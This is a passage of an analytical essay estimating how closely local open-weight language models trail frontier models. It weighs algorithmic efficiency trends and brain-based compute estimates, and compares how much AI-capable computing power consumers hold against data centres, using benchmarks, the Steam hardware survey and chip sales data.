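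*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models answered 71% of questions at least as well as frontier models in 2025, up from 23% in 2023. The test used single chat and reasoning questions, and a model that does well on these may still fail at work that takes hours.

### Local models in 2026

Epoch AI has not updated its comparison for consumer cards, but it has measured an average lag of four months since January 2026 for open-weight models of any size. Most of the leading open-weight models need a data centre or an expensive workstation, so models that run on consumer cards are probably further behind.

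In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium setting, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Both scored 42 on the company's index, when the best models scored 57.

Qwen3.8 27B followed on August 14, 2026. It scored only one point below GLM-5.2, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Osman had just predicted that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and had called that conservative. On this one index, a model came that close within a few weeks or months. The previous version, Qwen3.6 27B, has nearly the same design and scored 38, according to *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026), a review by Qubrid AI, which rents out access to the model. Qubrid attributes the whole 14-point gain to further training,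 so the new version runs on the same cards as the old one.

The best closed models reached a score of 52 in about March 2026, which gives Qwen3.8 27B a lag of five or six months. This date is based on *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a model about 3.4 months older, in June 2026. The lag is approximate, since Artificial Analysis revised the index slightly over the summer. The best closed models had also improved by then, and The Decoder reported a score of 61 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

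Epoch AI's own capabilities index suggests a longer lag. *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, from Epoch AI, lists a score of 144 for the mixture-of-experts model from February 2026, the same as for an open-weight model that Google released in April. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached about 140 in January 2025, according to an earlier Epoch AI dataset. If the scores are comparable, the lag was probably around a year. The 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months therefore still looks about right, with the best local model of August 2026 at the short end.

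Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 overall but did much worse on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises made-up ones, scoring −42 against GPT-5's −10. Artificial Analysis links the gap to size, because a model with fewer weights can store fewer facts, and reasoning for longer can't supply the missing ones. Giving a local model access to a search engine can partly make up for this.

### Long tasks

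The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is larger on agent tasks. It could be, because in these tasks a model works through many steps with tools, and each mistake can spoil the rest.

Some of the evidence counts against the idea. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at its medium setting. Qubrid reports that Qwen3.8 27B scored less than a point above Claude Opus 4.8, a recent frontier model, on a later version of the same index. In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.8 27B scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, compared with 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison is unfair to Opus, because Qwen corrected faulty problems and tested the other models on the corrected set, but used the published score for Opus.

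Qwen3.8 27B does worse on harder tests. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer by typing commands. On version 2.1, Qwen3.8 27B completes 79.8% of the tasks (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completes 91.4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The local model thus fails more than twice as often. If a job required five such tasks, and success on each were independent, Fable would finish the job 64% of the time and Qwen 32%. On version 4.1, Qwen3.8 27B completes only 5.6% of the tasks, and on a version made of scientific research tasks, 0.5%.

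A new test may be hard for every model, so the low scores on the newest tests don't measure a lag, but they do show how much the choice of test matters. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index around harder tasks, Qwen3.8 27B's score fell from 52 to 20, although the model had not changed. The comparisons from August mostly used tests that the best models had nearly mastered, which makes the gap look small.

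Speed is a more definite handicap. Qwen3.8 27B does well partly because it reasons at great length. When Willison asked it for a single drawing, the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 of output, according to Qubrid. An RTX 5090 running at 81 tokens per second needs more than five minutes for that. A Mac with an M4 Pro chip, which reads memory at 273 gigabytes per second, would need at least 25 minutes with the 4-bit version unless it used speculative decoding. A programmer who writes the blog Pedal Assist Coding found that the model gave good results on a Mac Studio but took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's hosted models.

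Owners can turn the reasoning off, but the model's score on the August index then drops from 52 to 35. Bandwidth therefore affects what a local model can do in a given time as well as how long people wait. What counts as a useful speed also depends on the job. Someone who wants help while typing needs an answer in seconds, but a program that works overnight can run slowly.

Georgi Gerganov, who wrote the software that many people use to run models at home, said he used Qwen3.6-27B almost every day for "small mundane tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He found it helpful but "nothing really impressive".

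### Ordinary laptops and phones

Most of these results come from gaming cards and expensive Macs. The table applies the same arithmetic to a wider range of machines, using the specifications in *Silicon Showdown* and assuming exactly 4 bits per weight. In practice, small models run well below the table's ceilings.

| Machine | Memory for the model | Bandwidth | Ceiling, 4 billion weights (2 GB) | Ceiling, 32 billion weights (16 GB) |
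|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 896 tokens/s | 112 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 504 tokens/s | 63 tokens/s |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | 480 tokens/s | Does not fit |
| Mac with M4 Pro | 64 GB, shared | 273 GB/s | 137 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 | 6 GB | 192 GB/s | 96 tokens/s | Does not fit |
| MacBook Air with M2 | 16 GB, shared | 102 GB/s | 51 tokens/s | Does not fit |

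Even the RTX 5080, a recent and expensive gaming card, has too little memory for the larger model. A laptop without a graphics card may have enough main memory but reads it slowly. One user on the forum Hacker News tried Qwen3.8 27B on such a laptop with 32 gigabytes and said it never even started reasoning. Another advised waiting for a version with about 9 billion weights or a mixture-of-experts version. The mixture-of-experts suggestion makes sense because a model that uses 3 billion weights at a time reads only about 1.5 gigabytes per token. With memory as fast as the MacBook Air's, it could generate at most 68 tokens per second, instead of 6 or 7. Alibaba has since released a model of this type, Qwen4 35B A3B, which is one of the two leaders in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a ranking of small open-weight models.

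Models with about 4 billion weights fit on almost any recent laptop and on phones with a few gigabytes to spare. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, released in March 2026, scored 27 on the index on which GPT-5 scored 42, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* (2026). Alibaba's flagship from the spring of 2025, which has 235 billion weights, scored 20. But the small model is weak at programming and completed only 18% of the tasks in a hard version of Terminal-Bench.

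Good measurements of speed on phones are scarce. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports more than 60 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which needs about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, but says only that this was on "edge hardware", a term that also covers single-board computers. Osman says an iPhone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, but he names neither the model nor a test. If he is right, phones are about two years behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 12 months for the best gaming cards.

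## How far better algorithms could cut the hardware needed

Models that run on gaming cards have trailed the frontier by roughly 6 to 12 months, so a consumer overhang would probably require a new method that can match a frontier model's performance with a small fraction of the hardware used today. Nobody knows how large that saving could be, but past software progress and the human brain both give some idea.

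### Chess on old computers

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 specialized chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) tested how much hardware a better program would have needed, using Stockfish 8, a strong program that searches through possible moves. About 10,000 matches, mostly against slowed-down versions of itself, showed how its strength fell as it examined fewer positions. Stockfish still matched Kasparov's rating at 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 desktop processor from 1994 runs about 70 million. By this measure, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

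In a second attempt, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021) used recorded speeds of Stockfish on old processors instead of a general measure of processor speed. This moved the date when a home computer could have played at Kasparov's level to 1997. The new result is probably closer to reality, in hippke's view, though the speeds for early machines could still be wrong by a factor of a few. The chess programs people had did not reach that level on a home computer until about 2006, nine years after the hardware was good enough.

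Better algorithms could make up for slower hardware only up to a point. Examining 128 times fewer positions per move lowered Stockfish's rating by 325 points, but at the slow end of the range, halving the number of positions just once lowered it by 335. The test also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which hippke acknowledged in a comment was almost unheard of on a 486. The experiment therefore measured a saving in computation, while home computers that run language models are usually short of memory.

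Chess programs that use neural networks, as language models do, scaled down less well to slow hardware. On a slow processor, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach the same rating, and its larger networks might not run on old machines. hippke also warned that if advanced AI depends on a new kind of chip, existing computers could not run it.

Some software progress consists of adapting to faster machines, so the measured rate of progress depends on which machine runs the test. Christiano (2021) raised this problem for chess engines in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and it also affects estimates for language models.

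### How fast language models need less computing

Most estimates of software progress concern training, where a drop in the computing needed for a model of a given ability lets more people afford to create one. But a consumer overhang depends mainly on inference, or running the model, because more machines can run a copy when inference takes less computing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and tracks how much training computation models needed to reach a given point on it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate, partly because it counts only models that reached a given level with less computation than any earlier model. Anson Ho gives a personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates the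 gain when training data and model size stay the same.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running models on the same tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a rougher trend.

| Source | What falls, for a fixed level of performance | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training computation, same data and model size | 1.6 |
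| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training computation | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Training computation, all stages | 10 (80% interval: 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training computation, all stages, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of inference | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference, better algorithms only | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Cost of inference | 5 to 10 |

The factor of 3 is the most useful one for home computers. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it using only open-weight models, whose sellers compete hard on price, and divided out the falling cost of chips. A model with a trillion weights needs about 16 times the memory of an RTX 5090. If memory needs also fell by a factor of 3 a year, a model with the same abilities would fit on the card in about two and a half years.

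Memory needs may fall more slowly than that. A mixture-of-experts design reduces calculation but not memory use, and part of the drop in cost comes from shorter answers. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Writing fewer tokens saves time on a home computer, but it doesn't help a model fit in memory.

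The rate also varies with difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of a given score fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks inference gets cheaper mainly through distillation (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. If he is right, new abilities appear first in data centres and reach home computers only after somebody has copied them into a smaller model.

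The training rates may exaggerate what a small group could gain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years. At that size, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding published figures for inventions they did not test.

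Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The biggest advance was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the results to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. Ho objects that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, but the general pattern still means that better algorithms give less help to someone trying to train a powerful model on a gaming PC.

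That pattern may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if computing were scarce for a long time, researchers might find methods that make better use of small training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the dependence on scale as weak evidence that past rates do not predict future ones well.

GPT-2, a small model, provides a check on these figures. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of 100 to software, with better training data as the largest part of the software gain. That is slightly less than a doubling each year from software.

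Progress could speed up if AI systems do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. It kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The main source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves, because published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

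### Estimating from the brain

These trends don't reveal how far the savings could eventually go. The brain may be a better guide, because it is a general intelligence whose parts scientists can roughly count. Joe Carlsmith estimated its computing power from the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from the same method:

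synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal = operations per second

Carlsmith used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second and 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

Byrnes prefers the low end and estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thinks the higher synapse count is based on the mistaken assumption that all neurons have as many connections as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also counts only one operation per signal, because some of what a synapse does may amount to simple logic.

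Byrnes then argues that a program would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer. Similarly, a 25 megahertz PC could imitate the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, well enough to play its games, but a perfect imitation needed 3 gigahertz, or 120 times the clock speed. Byrnes guesses that not simulating neurons could reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, and admits that he gives no justification for the number. He therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, which is slightly more than the 0.83 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s an RTX 4090 can do.

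Byrnes's estimate of memory is less secure. He assumes that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He explains this low figure by the fact that synapses calculate as well as store. If the brain uses a piece of information in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses for it. An RTX 4090 can hold 10 gigabytes in memory and read all of it 100 times per second.

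In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his conclusion because he thought his estimate left enough margin. But 100 gigabytes is four times what the card can hold, and a card with enough memory and the same bandwidth could read it only ten times per second. The best argument for his conclusion is that people use only a small part of what they know in any one thought, so a program might not have to read all 100 gigabytes each time.

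Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed, by which he meant AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would take about 3,600 such cards, for AI that met a much lower standard.

His estimate applies three years after the method becomes widely known, but a hardware overhang depends on what the software needs when it first appears. If the first version needed a data centre and took three years to run on gaming cards, it would reach homes even more slowly than today's models do. Byrnes doubts that the first version would need a data centre, because researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones.

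### One card or a hundred

One commenter under the post accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ signals per second but not the conclusion. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense calculations, where it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. But the brain's connections are sparse. In any patch of cortex, at least nine out of ten possible connections don't exist. A card that filled the gaps with zeros would have to do about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

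The commenter thought memory bandwidth was the tighter limit in practice. If the card has to fetch about one byte for each signal, the number of cards needed is

10¹⁴ bytes per second / 10¹² bytes per second per card = 100 cards.

On this view, even if the brain stores little information, that wouldn't reduce the computing power needed, because a compact program usually has to do more work to find a given piece of information. For example, a compressed model of a three-dimensional scene uses all its numbers to compute a single point, whereas a larger model with an index can look the point up in a few steps.

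Byrnes had answered a similar objection by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ operations for something like one thought, and that the brain's language areas use ten times as many. If the brain's many synapses saved calculation, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3. The commenter estimated that the two figures were much closer, and added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3 does. Neither can say exactly what counts as one thought, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

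Even 100 cards could have too little memory. If each synapse needed one byte, the model would need 100,000 gigabytes, the combined memory of more than 4,000 RTX 4090s. Another commenter calculated 68,000 gigabytes in the same way. Byrnes lists a mistake about memory as one of the most likely reasons he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

The hardware needed depends heavily on whether a program can use the same stored numbers for many calculations each time it reads them, as a card does when it serves several users at once. If it can, a brain-like model might run on one card. If every connection needs its own number, no home computer could run the model. A hundred cards would still be cheap for a company, so the discovery of such a model could create an overhang in data centres but not in homes.

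### A new method from a small group

Byrnes later went further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he expects a different kind of AI to overtake language models. He thinks language models will never be able to found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help. People can do this, so he takes the human cortex as proof that a better learning algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which suggests that the algorithm is fairly simple.

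He thinks one gaming card might be enough to train such a system as well as run it. One reason, given in his earlier post, is that raising a person to be a competent engineer at 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. For language models, one published estimate of the same ratio is several hundred million.

Byrnes expects that once the method did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research would make it better than people at almost everything. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on today's kind of AI, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Tens of thousands of groups could then train their own systems. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if one consumer graphics card were enough to train dangerous AI, governments could probably no longer control it by controlling computing power.

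The slow progress of small language models is consistent with this view. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and a correction to how developers balance model size against training data, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made it only about 10 times more efficient since 2018. If researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find an approach, a new approach would not need years of tuning. Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and it is only one case.

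No such method is in sight, and with so much money at stake, one might expect somebody to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare but gives examples of inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He adds that researchers studying cause and effect were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

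Past experience is also evidence against a breakthrough on a single card. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest advances needed a great deal of computing to develop and test. An invention as important as the Transformer could look unremarkable in a small experiment. Byrnes could reply that his method would improve much faster with scale than today's models do, so its advantage would show early. That is possible, but nobody has yet demonstrated that faster improvement.

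Existing models may get there first. Byrnes says they never will, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay and accepts that he could be wrong. The models' progress has sped up since he wrote it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to Tadepalli, METR found that this length doubled every 131 days from 2023. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 110 days. A later method that needed less hardware would still allow many more copies to run, but AI of that ability would already exist.

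### What each side would have to show

Supporters of the strong claim need a working program as evidence, because counting synapses can show only that such a program might exist. The program could be small, but it would have to learn something difficult with far less computing than a Transformer and keep that advantage when scaled up. To matter for home computers, it would also have to fit in the 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory on a gaming graphics card.

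Those who think a brain-like program needs a hundred cards would have to show that no compact program can do the same work. Evidence that some abilities always disappear when a model shrinks would support their view. A loss of reasoning ability would be stronger evidence than a loss of facts, because a search engine can often supply missing facts.

People who expect language models to arrive first have the clearest test of Byrnes's main premise, which would be wrong if one of these models founded a company and ran it successfully for years without help. Whether a home computer could run that model would still depend on the model's size.

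## How much computing power consumers own

The argument's second premise is that many suitable machines exist. Nobody keeps a register of the world's home computers, so every figure for their combined computing power is estimated from sales, prices or surveys. Some of these estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and most include machines that could never hold a capable model.

### Earlier counts

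Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made the most detailed early count, covering 60 kinds of technology from 1986 to 2007. They estimated that all the world's computers together could carry out about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007, according to AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*. The power of general-purpose computers had grown by 61% a year. Specialised devices, including graphics chips, had grown by 86% a year and had 32 times as much power as general-purpose computers.

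Extending those growth rates soon gave impossible results. The researcher Vipul Naik used the inventory to estimate that the world's computers could perform 10²² to 10²⁴ operations per second in 2014. Grace (2016) multiplied a slightly updated version of this estimate by the price of hardware, about $3 for a billion operations per second, which implied that the world's computers were worth between 40% and 4,000% of all the world's wealth.

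AI Impacts estimated the world's computing power from spending on hardware. The world spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015. At $3 per billion operations per second, $300 billion buys 10²⁰ operations per second. After allowing for older machines still in use, and assuming that the total had not shrunk since 2007, AI Impacts estimated 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second for the end of 2015. That implies growth of at most 25% a year since 2007, a slowdown that AI Impacts could not explain. It now labels the page with this estimate out of date.

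AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) used a similar method for graphics chips. It took consultants' figures for yearly sales of graphics chips, multiplied each year's sales by the computing power a dollar bought that year, and subtracted the chips that had probably failed. The best guess was about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range from 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, made up less than 1% of the total.

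The chip lifespans were the weakest part of the estimate. AI Impacts assumed an average of six years, based on anecdotes. For the low estimate it used three years, which is typical of data centres, and for the high one it assumed that every graphics chip sold since 2010 still worked. The consultants' reports were behind a paywall, so it was unclear which chips they covered. They probably included the graphics circuits inside Apple's devices. They certainly included chips in data centres, so the total is an upper limit on what consumers owned.

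### Converting to the same precision

AI Impacts counted operations on 32-bit numbers, but Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on 8-bit numbers, which are closer to what AI models use. An RTX 4090 gaming card does about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, more than an H100's 67 trillion. But it does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a third of the H100's 1,979 trillion.

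Comparing memory bandwidth gives nearly the same result, since an RTX 4090 reads its memory at 0.30 times the speed of an H100. The 8-bit unit is therefore a fair guide to how fast gaming cards run a model for one user, even though arithmetic speed is seldom the limit.

Nvidia's recent gaming cards do 8-bit arithmetic eight times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic because they have special circuits for it. Many older cards and built-in graphics chips lack these circuits and gain much less speed from 8-bit arithmetic. If the average speedup across the chips in AI Impacts' estimate was between two and eight times, the estimate's total for early 2023 comes to 4 to 16 million H100-equivalents.

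### A rough inventory

The table estimates consumer-owned computing power in late 2026 by type of machine. Some of the inputs come from published counts. Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, and Sony had sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles by late 2025. The other machine counts and all the average speeds are assumptions chosen to be plausible, and the ranges show how much the result changes if they are wrong.

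| Type of machine | In use | Typical memory for a model | Average speed, 8-bit (trillion per second) | Total in millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PCs | 130–250 million | 8–16 GB | 80–180 | 11 (5–23) |
| Macs with Apple's own chips | 100–150 million | 8–16 GB, shared | 15–40 | 1.2 (0.8–3) |
| PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles | 100–140 million | 10–16 GB, shared | 20–50 | 1.8 (1–3.5) |
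| Smartphones | 4–6 billion | 4–12 GB, shared | 2–15 | 15 (4–45) |

The central estimate for gaming PCs uses 180 million machines at 120 trillion operations per second, slightly faster than an RTX 3060, a mid-range card from 2021. That gives

180,000,000 × 120 / 1,979 ≈ 11 million H100-equivalents.

This estimate falls within the converted range from AI Impacts. One method starts from money spent and the other from machines in use, so the agreement is mildly reassuring, though both could still be off by a factor of two.

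The estimate for phones is the least certain in the table. Phones would hold most of the world's computing power if the average phone were as fast as a recent iPhone, but only a tenth of that amount if it were as fast as a cheap Android phone from several years ago. The table leaves out household PCs without a graphics card. There are several hundred million of these, but 500 million at 5 trillion operations per second each would add only about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

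The four types total about 29 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 11 to 75 million. This is the largest number that anyone could reasonably quote for consumer hardware, and more than half of this computing power is in phones, which can hold only small models.

### Memory sizes in the Steam survey

Valve's monthly survey of Steam users is the best public evidence about the memory in gaming PCs. In July 2026, 16 gigabytes became the most common amount of graphics memory for the first time, at 25.9% of surveyed machines, while 25.3% had 8 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026).

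The result did not last. For November, HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that 35.0% of machines had 8 gigabytes and only 17.1% had 16. The share with 12 gigabytes had risen to 20.8%, from 12.9% in July, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), and the share with 24 gigabytes had fallen from 5.4% to 2.3%.

Changes this large can't be real, because even if Steam had no more users than in 2021, about 12 million machines would have had to lose their 16-gigabyte cards in four months. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks the swings look more like a sampling error or a change in how the software detects memory. The survey is noisy in general, and a month earlier Judd had reported that October's results reversed many of September's changes.

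The earlier rise is suspicious too. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) reports that only 6.8% of machines had graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory in August 2025. Reaching 25.9% in less than a year would require at least 25 million more machines with such cards, at a time when their prices were rising. Part of the increase came from a correction to the survey. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026) reports that Valve fixed a fault in its memory readings and began to report the graphics chip with the most memory in each machine.

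That rule can inflate the figures. Many processors have built-in graphics that use the computer's main memory, so a laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics card might count as a 16-gigabyte machine. HotHardware suspected that built-in graphics, or main memory misread as graphics memory, explained much of July's result. The highest-ranked card with 16 gigabytes, the RTX 5060 Ti, was in only 2.4% of machines, and Nvidia also sells an 8-gigabyte version. A Tom's Hardware reader noticed that the share of machines listed with 64 gigabytes had grown by half a percentage point in a month, although no gaming card has that much.

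November's figures seem to better reflect the cards people own. The most common card, the RTX 5070, has 12 gigabytes of memory and was in 3.7% of the machines. The survey also covers only Steam users, whose machines are probably better than the average home computer, so these shares can't be generalized to all PCs.

### How many machines can hold a 30-billion-weight model

At 4 bits per weight, a model with about 30 billion weights needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, or a Mac with 32. The next table applies November's shares to 180 million gaming PCs. It is based on an ordinary model with the small cache of the newest designs, with 2 gigabytes set aside for other software. It includes only the four memory sizes that HardverFokusz.hu lists.

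| Memory on the card | Largest model that fits, 4 bits | Share of machines with at least this much | Number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | About 10 billion weights | 75% | 135 million |
| 12 GB | About 18 billion | 40% | 72 million |
| 16 GB | About 25 billion | 19% | 35 million |
| 24 GB | About 40 billion | 2.3% | 4 million |

The list omits the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. Including it would raise the last number to perhaps 5 million. This estimate is very uncertain. It would be 3 million with 130 million gaming PCs and November's share, and 14 million with 250 million PCs and July's share.

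Apple doesn't publish how much memory its customers choose, but if 3% to 10% of the Macs in use have at least 32 gigabytes, 3 to 15 million Macs could hold the model, with a central guess of 7 million. Almost no phones can hold it, and neither can consoles, which have at most about 16 gigabytes and reserve part of that for their own software.

This puts the number of suitable home computers, *M* × *f* in the formula for the number of copies, at about 12 million, with a range from 6 to 29 million. That is more than enough to worry someone concerned about criminals, but these machines hold only a small part of consumers' computing power. If a card with 24 gigabytes or more averages 450 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a large Mac averages 50 trillion, together they have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the nominal consumer total.

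The number of possible copies also changes abruptly with the size of the model. Popular models with 27 billion weights come in files of 16.8 gigabytes, slightly too large for 16-gigabyte graphics cards. If somebody reduced one to 13 gigabytes without making it noticeably worse, the number of gaming PCs able to hold it would jump from about 5 million to about 36 million. A further cut to 9 gigabytes would double that. Because graphics cards come in only a few memory sizes, steady progress in shrinking models could cause sudden jumps in the number of possible copies.

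A mixture-of-experts model is another way past the limit. In November, 37.4% of the machines in the Steam survey, or 67 million out of 180 million, had 32 gigabytes of main memory. A model with 35 billion weights that uses 3 billion at a time would take up about 19 gigabytes of that memory and read about 1.6 gigabytes for each token. The main memory of an ordinary desktop delivers 50 to 90 gigabytes per second, which allows at most 30 to 55 tokens per second. That is fast enough for most purposes, though the model is weaker than an ordinary one of the same size.

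Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on which model people want to run. A few million gaming PCs can run the best local models quickly, and tens of millions could run a somewhat weaker model.

### Data centres have overtaken homes

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of specialised AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its data for the largest manufacturers ended in October or early November 2025 because of when they report sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025.

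The computing power sold each quarter is still growing very fast, though growth has slowed since the boom of 2023. Epoch AI found that it had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You gives the newest figure, a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024.

Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (autumn 2026) that the total stock grew 2.6-fold in a year. About 16 million H100-equivalents had been sold by September 2025, so the total should have been roughly 42 million a year later. Extending the quarterly sales at You's growth rate gives about 40 million. Both totals count chips sold, and buyers can take three months or more to install them, so the number in use was probably nearer 33 million.

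Gaming PCs, at 11 million H100-equivalents, have about a quarter as much computing power as the AI chips. About three years earlier, in early 2023, consumers clearly owned most of the world's computing power suitable for AI. The AI chip sales that Epoch AI lists from the start of 2022 to March 2023 add up to only about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and AI Impacts' total for graphics chips, converted to the same unit, was 10 to 40 times as large. The real ratio was somewhat lower, because Epoch's list leaves out chips sold before 2022 and AI Impacts' total includes chips in data centres.

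Computing power is growing far more slowly in homes than in data centres. If a graphics card lasts six years and its replacement is twice as fast, the total computing power of gaming PCs grows by about 12% a year and takes six years to double. The total computing power of AI chips doubles in about nine months. If both trends continue, the data centres' lead over gaming PCs will double roughly every ten months.

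The AI chips' lead is much larger when only home computers that can hold a capable model are counted. Those able to run a 30-billion-weight model have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents between them, or 3% as much as the AI chips. Google alone added more than that in the third quarter of 2026, when its manufacturing partner Broadcom delivered an estimated 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

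Even these comparisons overstate the relative power of consumer hardware. Li found that the capacity of data centres to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. H100-equivalents don't capture other improvements in newer chips that matter for inference.

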